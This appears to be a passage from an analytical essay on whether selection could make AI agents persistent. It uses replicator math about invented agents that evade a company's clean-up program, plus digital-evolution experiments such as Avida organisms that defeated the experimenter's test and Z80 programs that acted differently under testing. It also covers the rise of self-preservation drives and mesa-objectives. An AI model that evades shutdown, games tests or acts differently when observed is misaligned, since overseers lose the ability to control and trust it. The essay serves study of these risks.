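Persistence rises by 0.3 points per generation although nobody selected for it and it gives the agents no advantage of its own. Under mild selection against persistence, with a gradient of −0.05, it still rises by 0.15 points. With a gradient of −0.1 it stays level, but the gain in task score falls from 0.8 to 0.65. If the covariance between persistence and task score were negative, selecting for good work would make the agents easier to stop. The sign of the covariance in a given population of agents has to be measured.

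An experiment on plants gives some idea of how well the equation works. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, used data from an experiment that bred fast-growing *Brassica rapa* plants for height alone, in one tall line and one short line. Twelve scent compounds and three measures of flower size all had positive genetic correlations with height, so they should have increased in the tall line and decreased in the short one. Most of the scents changed in the predicted direction, although about half of the predictions were uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. Contrary to the prediction, flower size barely changed in the tall line and increased in the short one.

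In a second experiment, bumblebees did the selecting for nine generations. Zu and colleagues estimated that direct selection was acting against three of the scents, but all three increased because they were linked to other traits. Persistence increases in the same way in the invented example when the company selects only mildly against it.

The matrix can also change. In the tall line, the heritable variance in height was about 2.8 square centimetres by the end, compared with about 23 in the unselected plants. Anyone who measured **G** once in a population of agents and assumed it would stay the same for hundreds of generations would probably be wrong.

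### Rare variants and small populations

In the replicator equation, shares change smoothly, which is a reasonable approximation for large numbers. If 0.1 per cent of agents are evasive, a population of a million contains a thousand of them, but a population of a thousand contains only one, which the company might happen to remove tomorrow. Biologists call such chance changes in a variant's share "drift".

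Suppose that in each period an evasive agent has a 5 per cent chance of removal, an 11 per cent chance of leaving one copy, and an 84 per cent chance of just carrying on. Let *x* be the probability that the line descending from a single agent eventually dies out. After one period the line has ended, or it still has one agent, or it has two agents whose lines must both die out. So

*x* = 0.05 + 0.84*x* + 0.11*x*².

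The relevant solution is *x* = 5/11. A variant that would take over under the replicator equation therefore has about a 45 per cent chance of disappearing if it starts as one agent, and about a 0.04 per cent chance if it starts as ten. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* traces the method of following a rare variant's carriers separately from the rest of the population to the statistician R. A. Fisher.

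A new variant is less likely to succeed in a population of fixed size, where it can spread only by displacing others. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* approximates the chance that a single new variant takes over a large population of this kind as 2*s*/*ρ*², where *s* is its fitness advantage and *ρ*² is the variance in the number of offspring. In the standard model, in which each generation completely replaces the last, *ρ*² is close to 1, so a variant with a 4 per cent advantage takes over about 8 per cent of the time. Much of the risk comes in the first generation, when *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of loss at about 37 per cent for a variant with a small advantage.

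Population size matters too. A company might have a fixed number of slots and copy one agent at a time, overwriting another at random. For such a company, the table shows the chance that a single evasive agent's descendants eventually fill every slot.

| Evasive agent's copying rate, compared with the others' | 10 slots | 1,000 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 4% higher | 12% | 3.8% |
| The same | 10% | 0.1% |
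| 4% lower | 8% | almost 0 |

With ten slots, luck almost completely hides the effect of selection, and a variant that selection disfavours still takes over the population one time in twelve. With a thousand, the advantage makes takeover nearly forty times as likely. The first figure for a thousand slots is about half the earlier 8 per cent because *ρ*² is about 2 under this scheme.

A variant that is usually lost by chance can still take over if it keeps arising. If the evasive variant arises fifty separate times in a population of a thousand agents, with a 3.8 per cent chance of taking over each time, the probability that it does so at least once is about 86 per cent. If evasive agents hide one another, drift could also raise their share above the 20 per cent threshold, after which selection would spread them further.

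These calculations assume that agents survive or disappear independently of one another, which is often false of software. If a company runs a thousand agents on one account, closing the account removes them all. Chance can therefore affect such a population as much as it affects a much smaller one.

### Selection on survival alone

A variant can also become more common through survival alone, without the copying in the earlier examples. Suppose a company starts with 500 compliant and 500 evasive agents and never copies any of them. As before, it removes 10 per cent of the compliant agents and 5 per cent of the evasive ones each period. After twenty periods, about 61 compliant and 179 evasive agents remain, so the evasive share has risen from 50 to about 75 per cent. The replicator equation still applies, with growth factors of 0.90 for compliant agents and 0.95 for evasive ones.

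Whether this counts as natural selection is disputed. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* quotes Godfrey-Smith, who calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". The difficulty, according to *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, is that without copying and mutation, selection may only sort the variants that were there at the start, and the variation can only shrink. The company in the example will never get an agent more evasive than those it began with, and eventually it will have no agents left.

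The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has a partial answer, which he developed for the Earth's biosphere. Things that never reproduce can still change, and those whose changes happen to help them last are more likely to be around later. An agent that rewrites its own memory file can change in this way, so one that has run for three years has probably picked up some habits that keep it running, even if nobody has ever copied it.

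In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how far selection can go without parents and offspring. The simulated environment produces two types of unit, A and B, and an extinction wipes out every unit at regular intervals. In the simplest case with different lifetimes, A and B units appear at the same rate, but A units last 10 time steps and B units last 20. B becomes the more common type after every extinction. This is selection on persistence alone, and it goes no further, because the same pattern returns each time.

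The result changed when the A units could alter their environment so that it produced more A units in future. These alterations outlasted the extinctions, and A soon dominated although its units lasted half as long as B's. When both types could do this and A was twice as good at it, neither took over. When Papale and colleagues doubled A's ability again, A dominated before the first extinction. In a grid of 100 linked environments, only one of which produced A units at the start, A became the majority after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced B after 35.

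An AI agent could benefit in the same way without copying itself. Suppose it writes its reports in a format that only agents of its kind read well. After the company shuts it down, the staff have a reason to order another of the same kind. This is lineage persistence, and it doesn't require the agent to resist shutdown. One could object that this is just indirect reproduction, and the two are hard to distinguish in software, since a company starts every new agent from a stored file anyway. Papale and colleagues also added no mutations, so their simulations show existing types becoming more or less common, not how new types arise.

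Adler (2026), in *From episodes to populations*, describes a process that does produce new types. Basic parts, A and B, flow into a population, and pairs drawn at random join. In his example, the compound AB lasts 10 generations, ABAB lasts 50, and every other compound falls apart at once. As AB accumulates, two copies of it meet more often and form ABAB, which then accumulates too. In a simulation with many possible patterns, the population became concentrated on families of long-lived ones, while a control in which all patterns were equally persistent stayed diverse. Agents that developers assemble from a shared library of prompts and tools could change in a similar way, if the components that stay in the library longest end up in the most new agents.

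A variant can also outlast others by making conditions worse for them. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) simulated two overlapping cycles in which microbes recycle a nutrient. By-products of one cycle could trigger a lasting change in the climate that suppressed a species the other cycle needed. The other cycle then disappeared, even when selection within its own species strongly favoured the genes that kept it going. In one comparison, slowing the climate's response relative to the microbes' generations prevented this.

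### What a growth factor leaves out

These equations use only rates and have no term for what happens inside an agent. The "evasive" agents have a growth factor of 1.06 because the company copies 11 per cent of them and removes 5 per cent, whether or not they intend to evade anything.

One evasive agent might survive through a fixed response, such as starting a long job whenever the clean-up program runs, and another through a persistence drive. If both have a growth factor of 1.06, the replicator equation predicts that they will spread equally fast. The company might not notice a difference between them until it changed the clean-up program.

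## What evolved in experiments with self-copying programs

The company and its evasive agents are fictional, but researchers have run real populations of self-copying programs since the early 1990s. Most of them are tiny, so a computer can run them for thousands of generations. The experiments show what selection produces when programs copy themselves, and some also show what happens when the experimenter tries to stop it.

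### Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray wanted to watch evolution in a second form of life, since biology has only one to study. His system, Tierra, is a block of computer memory that he called the soup. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives its usual size as 60,000 bytes. He put one program into it, the ancestor, whose 80 instructions only copied the program. The soup has room for 750 programs of that length. Each program has its own simulated processor, and occasional random errors introduce variation.

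Ray wrote the ancestor for debugging and did not design it to evolve, as he explains in *The Tierran Ancestor* (1995). The program looks for two patterns of blank instructions that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and sets the copy running. It keeps making new copies in an endless loop.

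When the memory fills up, a routine that Ray called the reaper removes the oldest programs and those that have made the most errors. Without it, he told the University of Delaware's Messenger, "the creatures would live forever" and there would be no room for new ones. A program with few errors may delay its removal, but old age still counts against it, so copying itself is the reliable way to keep its code in memory.

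Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts. Some of the new programs were parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying. When the ancestor calls its copying routine, it specifies a pattern and the system searches nearby memory for a match. A parasite makes the same call, and the system finds the routine in a neighbour. The parasite can use it because Tierra prevents programs from writing in one another's memory, but not from running one another's code. A parasite is shorter than its host, so each copy takes less processor time.

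Hosts whose patterns no longer matched the parasites' calls then had an advantage, until parasites with new patterns overcame this defence. Hyper-parasites captured the processor of any parasite that tried to run their code, and used it to copy themselves. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats seized processors as they passed between group members.

Throughout, only lineages persisted. A hyper-parasite has no general means of detecting threats, though it may look as if it is defending itself. It is a short program whose instructions happen to divert a processor, so nothing in Tierra deserves to be called a drive. The parasites did not frustrate Ray, who had hoped for diversity. He was more worried that evolution in the machine code of real computers might produce viruses that kept changing and so would be hard to eradicate. He therefore ran Tierra on a simulated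 computer, where its programs were only data.

Almost any random change to a program in ordinary machine code breaks it. Ray gave Tierra's simulated computer a language of just 32 instructions, with no numbers in them, so that mutated programs would be more likely to work.

### Avida's test for fast copiers

Avida resembles Tierra, but its programs, called organisms, run faster and so copy themselves faster if they perform certain calculations. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, but this speed advantage interfered, so he decided to stop the population from getting any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured its copying rate. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

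Copying rates stayed level for a time and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. In the test they appeared not to reproduce, so the system let them back into the main population, where they copied quickly.

Ofria then gave the test inputs the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time, at random. One that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow enough to pass. Since the system tested only new mutants, exact copies of an organism that had passed once did not have to pass again. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing, as the population ran, any organism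 that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the evasive agents of the previous section, and the organisms' behaviour worked directly against the experimenter. They defeated his test by stopping copying when they received certain numbers, which gave them an advantage only because of the test.

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to animals that play dead in front of a predator, but the halting is a fixed response. When Ofria changed the numbers, mutation produced organisms with a different trick, and those spread. Somebody who watched only the average copying rate would have seen the population get round one obstacle and then another, much as an agent with a drive would. But the flexibility came from new mutants. Each organism had only the trick it was born with, and none worked out a new one. The distinction would not have helped Ofria,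 since his first two tests had failed either way.

The case shows that selection can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, and do not report how many of Ofria's populations evolved to halt.

### Copying without an ancestor

Ray and Ofria started with programs that could already copy themselves. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They used a programming language, BFF, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system joins pairs of strings end to end, runs each pair as a single program and cuts the result in half. A running program can overwrite any part of the joined string, including its own code. The system does not score the strings, and it never adds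 or removes any.

Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. One of these programs copied itself backwards over its partner, but because it was a palindrome, the copy was identical to the original.

A copier could easily disappear before it spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a single hand-written copier among the random strings, its descendants took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs. A string is second in its pair half of the time, and the first string's code may then destroy it. A single evasive agent in a large population runs the same risk.

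Whether copiers appear also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant that allows a 25-byte copier, but still none arose. In both languages a hand-written copier often took over quickly, so selection worked once a copier existed.

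Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other. Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, revised this conclusion in a follow-up. In *BFF*, they built a detector that recognises an individual copier before it has spread, and used it to count how many programs the system produced, on average, before the first copier appeared.

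| Source of the programs | Programs before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Strings that run in pairs, as in the original experiment | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |

So random bytes produce copiers faster than the paired runs do, if they include enough instructions. With small mutations to existing strings, uniformly random bytes did far worse than the paired runs, but mixtures rich in instructions could still beat them. Copiers do need pairing to spread, because they spread by overwriting other strings. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that assembled code from too many earlier pieces, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

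These strings are not born and do not die, so the only thing that persists is a pattern of bytes that keeps overwriting others. The pattern has no drive, and it could not work against a task because the experimenters set the programs none. But the pattern persisted without the experimenters rewarding persistence or building it in, which removes a possible objection to the evolutionary argument, that somebody must first do one or the other.

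### Programs with work to do

An AI agent that nobody finds useful is unlikely to last long, so the more relevant case is programs that also have a job. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial to calculate.

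In every epoch, the system tests each program on three random inputs. A program that gets any of them wrong has a 30 per cent chance of interacting with another. One that gets all three right has a chance of

*p* = 1 − *C* × *k*/512,

where *k* is the average number of steps it took, 512 is the most it may take, and *C*, normally 0.3, sets the penalty for running time. A correct program therefore interacts between 70 and 100 per cent of the time. But an interaction only gives it the opportunity to copy itself, and it has to supply the copying instructions.

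Over a million epochs, programs that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials evolved from the random bytes. At first, though, selection for lineage persistence worked against the experimenters' purpose, and the number of solved polynomials fell as copiers spread. The earliest successful copiers used a long chain of instructions that filled the entire program, with each pair of instructions copying two bytes. Programs that could only copy themselves sooner or later overwrote those that calculated their polynomials perfectly but could not copy themselves.

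The conflict ended when a second type of copier replaced the first. It used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes and left the rest free for arithmetic. It was also harder for mutations to break, and it still took over, though more slowly, when Cicala and colleagues removed the advantage for solving polynomials. As in Avida, blocking one route led to a different one. When they deleted that instruction and its close relatives from the language, another compact copier evolved that used a loop to copy one byte at a time.

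Under the penalty for running time, many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. Unexpectedly, in a minority of runs they also came to behave differently in tests and in interactions. During a test, one of the processor's storage locations held the input, which was non-zero fifteen times out of sixteen. During an interaction, it always held zero. Some programs stopped early if the number was not zero and kept running if it was zero. This became more common as the penalty increased. At the highest penalty, *C* = 0.7, a correct program that used all its steps had no better chance of interacting than one that failed.

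These programs still gave correct answers, so they are a milder case than Ofria's organisms, which defeated the test. In one respect, though, they are more worrying. Ofria's test deleted the programs that failed it, so organisms that could detect it had an obvious advantage. Cicala and colleagues only penalized programs for wasted time, yet the behavior still evolved. Again, each program had a fixed response to one number and nothing resembling a drive.

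Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system copied the programs. Programs no longer needed space for copying instructions and always produced exact offspring, and the population solved more of the hard polynomials than it did when programs had to copy themselves.

### Language models that copy themselves

In the first version of Hintze's self-copying language models, nearly every error in the inherited text broke the program that trains the next model, leaving few working variants for selection to act on. This is Ray's brittleness problem again. Hintze solved it by adding 48 lines of settings, such as the model's size and learning rate, that an error could change without stopping the program from running.

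He then made a deliberately bad copier and let a population of 100 evolve. Each model could use 40 trillion calculations, part of them for its own training and one trillion for each offspring. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring, but only two of them were exact copies. Two mutations later, a descendant used 14.5 trillion and had 25 offspring, of which 21 were exact. Over 16 generations the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent, although in the first few generations only about a tenth of the population could reproduce at all.

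That improvement depended on what the selection rule rewarded. In an earlier experiment, Hintze had chosen the parents that used the least computation for training. One mutant had destroyed its own settings and barely trained its model, so it used very little. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. A selection rule can thus favour a variant that ends its own lineage if the rule measures something that usually, but not always, accompanies successful reproduction.

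In another set of experiments, the offspring inherited the model's weights directly. Each model wrote a program that copied the weights and changed a few of them at random. Hintze selected the models by how well they played a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The ancestor handled half of the blocks correctly, and its descendants reached only 57 to 60 per cent on average. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out as harmful changes accumulated.

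Twelve populations survived that rate because they stopped mutating. In nearly all of their working models, the same two characters had turned the rest of the mutation instruction into a comment, which the computer ignored, so every child was identical to its parent. A model like this has no broken offspring, so its descendants take over, but they can never get better at the game. Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which digital organisms that could evolve their own mutation rates also turned mutation off. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which identical children had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

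The frozen populations are the clearest case of a lineage persisting at the expense of the experimenter's purpose. Hintze wanted models that improved at the game, but selection favoured models that stayed as they were. They resisted change because two characters disabled one line of code, not because they valued anything about themselves.

Anything that selection did not act on decayed. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts to carry, written as questions and answers, and selected it only for accurate and efficient copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had errors and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. A safety rule in the notes that an agent passes on would be just as prone to decay if agents that lost the rule did as well as those that kept it.

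### From small programs to capable agents

The results that depend only on selection should carry over to larger systems. If a company's test differs from normal use in some consistent way, a variant can spread by responding to the difference. It does not need to understand what a test is, since even 32-byte programs can respond this way.

The speed of these experiments is a poor guide to how fast AI agents might evolve. Cicala and colleagues needed up to a million epochs, and no developer will put an agent through that many versions. But their programs evolved through random changes to bytes, while people and language models edit agents with some idea of what will work. A larger share of such edits should survive, and a single edit can have a much larger effect than a changed byte.

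Reproduction also takes much more computation for large models, at least by Hintze's method. He had a real language model with 600 million parameters, small by current standards, train a successor from scratch. After two days on a rented data-centre chip, the successor's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks was only about a third of its parent's. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Copying the weights takes little computation, and researchers have tested whether frontier models can do it, but exact copies don't evolve. Hintze suggests that a model might copy its weights and then train the copy on a body of text, which it would also pass on with variations, but he did not test this.

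None of the experiments produced a persistence drive. This is weak evidence about capable agents, because a program of 32 bytes or 80 instructions has hardly any room to represent its own future, let alone to weigh different ways of securing it. In Avida, a second way past the test appeared only when new mutants arose. A capable agent might recognise a test from many different clues and find another way past it within a single run, so that one individual would have the flexibility that only the population had in Ofria's experiment. Experiments on agents that learn, including those in which the reward function itself evolves, could test whether selection would turn that flexibility towards persistence.

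## How selected behaviour becomes an internal goal

Selection acts only on what agents do, so a population can persist under pressure without any drives, as Ofria's organisms did. Moving from persistent behaviour to a drive to persist requires a separate argument, which is easy to skip because the animals people know best usually have both.

### When a drive does better than fixed responses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each period an agent has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a threat, such as a clean-up program or an unpaid bill, that removes it unless it reacts correctly. A fixed response deals with one kind of threat, but it slows the agent's work and so lowers its copying rate by 0.2 percentage points. A persistence drive deals with 80 per cent of threats of any kind, but watching for them and working out what to do lowers the copying rate by 2 points. If all kinds of threat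 are equally common, the total loss to the agent's growth, from both slower copying and removals, is as follows.

| Kinds of threat | Loss with the best set of fixed responses | Loss with a drive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 point | 4 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 4 points |

With five kinds of threat, selection favours the agent with five reflexes. With a hundred, each reflex prevents only 0.1 points of removals and carries a penalty of 0.2, so having no reflexes is better than having any, and selection strongly favours the agent with the drive to persist.

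Drives also have an advantage over reflexes against new threats. An agent with a drive can react the first time it meets one, whereas a new reflex cannot evolve until the right mutation occurs. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) notes that agents in an open world cannot replay past choices and improve on them, even though the behaviour they need to survive may change a great deal over time. Such agents have to learn as they go, which requires a goal.

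A stable environment has the opposite effect. Learning takes time and involves mistakes, so where conditions stay the same, evolution tends to replace learned behaviour with inborn behaviour. This is one part of the Baldwin effect. (The other is that learning can speed up evolution by letting agents survive with genes that are only nearly right.) If owners always shut their agents down in the same way, the agents are more likely to evolve a reflex than an internal goal.

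The overhead of a drive also depends on what the agent can already do. A 32-byte program has no room for one. An agent that already makes plans and predicts their results would only have to apply those abilities to its own continuation. If this reduced the overhead from 2 points to 0.2, selection would favour the drive with as few as 12 kinds of threat. So selection should favour drives more readily in capable agents, provided that a variant with a drive arises.

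### Agents that inherit what they value

A single agent can learn little from natural selection, because it can't learn anything from its own death. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* quotes the computer scientist David Ackley, who looked for the least informative teacher possible and decided that it was death. An agent gets a lot of information about its surroundings from its senses, but *Learning and evolution* points out that this information reflects only very indirectly how well the agent is doing. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning therefore depends on an innate evaluation of actions, such as pain, and that this evaluation has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

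Ackley and his colleague Michael Littman had built a world in which this could happen. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), they asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. The world contains plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Each agent has two small neural networks: an action network that turns what the agent senses into a move, and an evaluation network that turns the same information into a single number measuring how good the agent's situation is.

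After each move, the agent compares the new number with the previous one. The learning rule makes that move more likely in similar situations if the number has gone up, and less likely if it has gone down. The agent inherits the starting weights of its action network, which change as it learns, and the weights of its evaluation network, which stay fixed for life. An agent that inherits a high value for nearby plants will learn to approach plants, while one that inherits a high value for nearby carnivores will learn to approach carnivores and is unlikely to leave many offspring.

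Selection can therefore act on goals through the behaviour they lead agents to learn. The evaluation network is a very simple endogenous goal, since Ackley and Littman did not specify what it should reward. They found that populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than populations with only one of the two.

They published few of their settings and no statistical tests, so for decades it was hard to say how large the advantage was. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent. Each trial ended after 2,000 steps, or earlier if every agent died.

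| Kind of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning again gave the best result, and with so many trials the difference isn't due to chance. But it was only 6 per cent better than learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. How the agents were built mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, the average rose to 1,277 steps with both processes and 1,149 with learning alone. Two thousand steps also gives evolution little time to improve anything. The world shows clearly how agents could inherit goals, but the new figures are only modest evidence that inherited goals helped much.

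Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit, until it died out. They describe its history partly in terms of the Baldwin effect and partly in terms of "shielding", in which one trait makes up for the faults of another, so that selection cannot remove the faulty one. Shielding can allow agents' goals to diverge from their behaviour. If inborn habits already keep agents fed and safe, their evaluation networks can deteriorate unnoticed over many generations, until the agents meet something for which they have no habit and have to learn again.

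### Why the best reward is not fitness

The obvious thing for an evolved agent to value would be fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this is often a bad choice. They kept fitness, which judges a whole life from outside, separate from reward, the signal from which the agent learns during that life. The best reward function, *r*\*, is the one whose owner achieves the highest fitness on average:

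*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], taken over all reward functions *r* that the agent could have.

Here *h* is the history of the agent's life when it learns from *r* in an environment drawn at random, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and lives. One available reward function rewards the agent directly for fitness, so the best function does at least as well as that one, and can do better.

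In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat at once or the food escapes. Fitness is the number of meals. They tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning different values to being hungry or just fed with the boxes in various states.

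The best reward function gave the most for having just eaten, but it also rewarded a half-open box. When food was always available, a hungry agent got 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open and slightly less than zero otherwise. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

In a second version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still rewarded opening them, so the agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared they already knew how to get it. Other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat enough and had lower fitness.

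The second experiment gave a more extreme result. A worm is hidden at the end of one of three short corridors, and when the agent eats it, another appears in a different corridor. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches it. Its reward is a weighted sum of two things, eating and doing something it has not done recently in the same place. These are the average numbers of worms that agents ate in 10,000 steps:

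| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one with no reward at all. The agent plans as if its current observations were all the information it needed, so it expects food where it found food before and gets stuck. A reward for novelty compensates by making it keep circling the corridors.

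Singh and colleagues searched almost every option rather than letting a population evolve, and they chose in advance which features a reward could include. Their agents couldn't die, so the experiments can't show whether the best reward would include a wish to persist. In their account, however, inherited reward reflects what is useful across many environments, while each agent learns what is particular to its own. The boxes in their experiments moved from one life to the next, but opening them was always useful. For agents that can be deleted, staying in operation is useful in nearly every environment where they can leave copies, so it is a good candidate for an inherited reward.

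### Proxy goals

Human beings are the standard example of creatures that do not pursue fitness. For most of history, people who wanted sex and became attached to babies were likely to leave descendants, whether or not they thought about having any. Reliable contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and many people use it to have few children or none. Sex and affection were proxy goals that went along with fitness while selection was shaping them, and people still value them for their own sake when they no longer lead to it. Egan's Phites are the reverse case, since they still want children after Daniel has made children impossible.

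Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, produced something similar in a computer simulation. Their agents decided when to mate and learned from a reward based on energy. As the agents learned, they chose to mate less, so learning worked against evolution, even though energy seems a sensible proxy because agents need it to survive. The problem disappeared when Griffioen and colleagues added a separate reward for mating.

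The contraception example is limited because modern contraception has existed for only a few generations. If the wish to have children for their own sake is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants and the wish should spread. A proxy goal that no longer promotes fitness is stable only if selection has stopped or is slow compared with the change in circumstances.

It is also uncertain which proxies AI agents would acquire. Selection for persistence might produce an agent that values a healthy account balance rather than its own persistence, because agents that ran out of money disappeared. Such an agent would resist a cut to its budget, but it might not object if its owner offered to freeze the account and switch the agent off, because the balance would be safe.

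Capable AI agents, however, may need proxies less than animals did. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by wanting as many descendants as possible, and that rewards for eating and sex have evolutionary value only because animals lack that understanding. AI agents don't fully understand the world either, but a language model learns about copying, deletion and server bills in training, whereas human ancestors evolved their desires without knowing what a gene was. If such agents evolved, some might come to value the continuation of their lineage fairly directly.

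### Objectives learned in training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to ordinary machine learning. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its score on some measure, called the base objective. The trained network might itself search through possible plans for ones that do well by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective. The base objective corresponds roughly to what evolution selects for, and the mesa-objective to human desires. The training score depends only on the network's outputs, so a network with any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs during training will score well.

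They expected this to be more likely when tasks are varied and the network has limited capacity, because one general search procedure takes less space than a separate rule for every case. A drive has much the same advantage over a list of reflexes.

Experiments since then support parts of the theory. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which reaching a coin earned the reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent kept collecting them even after it had enough for every chest. It had learned to treat a means as an end, and an agent could come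 to value its own continued operation in the same way.

The behaviour of these agents doesn't show that they search for plans internally, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found better evidence of internal search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Nobody had built planning into the network, but the researchers could read its intended pushes from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its moves changed to match. The earlier agents had learned an unintended goal, but the Sokoban network was trying to solve the puzzle, as its trainers wanted. Neither experiment found a network that plans towards an unintended goal.

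Training is only partly comparable to evolution. Evolution shapes a genome, and the animal then learns most of what it does, as in Ackley and Littman's world. Training directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, so it can correct a bad habit without having to change an inherited reward. Agents that copy their prompts and memories and also learn as they work would be more like animals than a network in training.

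### Two senses of "goal"

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that arguments of this kind use the word "goal" for two very different things. In *What Does AI Want?*, part of his exchange with Müller and colleagues, he argues that evolved creatures have bundles of non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to preserve itself, whereas digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that are programmed and depend on context. If nobody asks a language model anything, he writes, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

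Boudry draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler adds that developers increasingly combine many specialised models, each of which runs briefly for one job, so there may be no lasting entity that could have a drive. When Müller and colleagues say that deception already emerges from training, Boudry answers that the models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread if the trick works, whereas a deployed model gains no comparable reproductive advantage from successful deception.

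This dispute is partly about words. Boudry ties goals to a history of replication, while a "drive", as defined earlier, is whatever organises an agent's behaviour across situations. A company whose agent keeps evading its clean-up program has the same problem under either definition, and Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. The substantive part of his claim is the prediction that, without the right history, an AI system's apparent drives should be shallow and vanish when the prompt or task changes.

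His picture of evolved goals is also too simple. Singh and colleagues mention experiments in which hungry rats would rather explore a new space than eat, so even hunger doesn't take priority in some contexts. Evolution doesn't always produce a deep impulse towards self-preservation either. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn once and die. Kelly reports that when Ackley edited the genes of his evolved creatures by hand, the edited ones did better as individuals, but their populations were always smaller. Selection favours lineages, and how much an individual values its own survival depends on how that affects its lineage.

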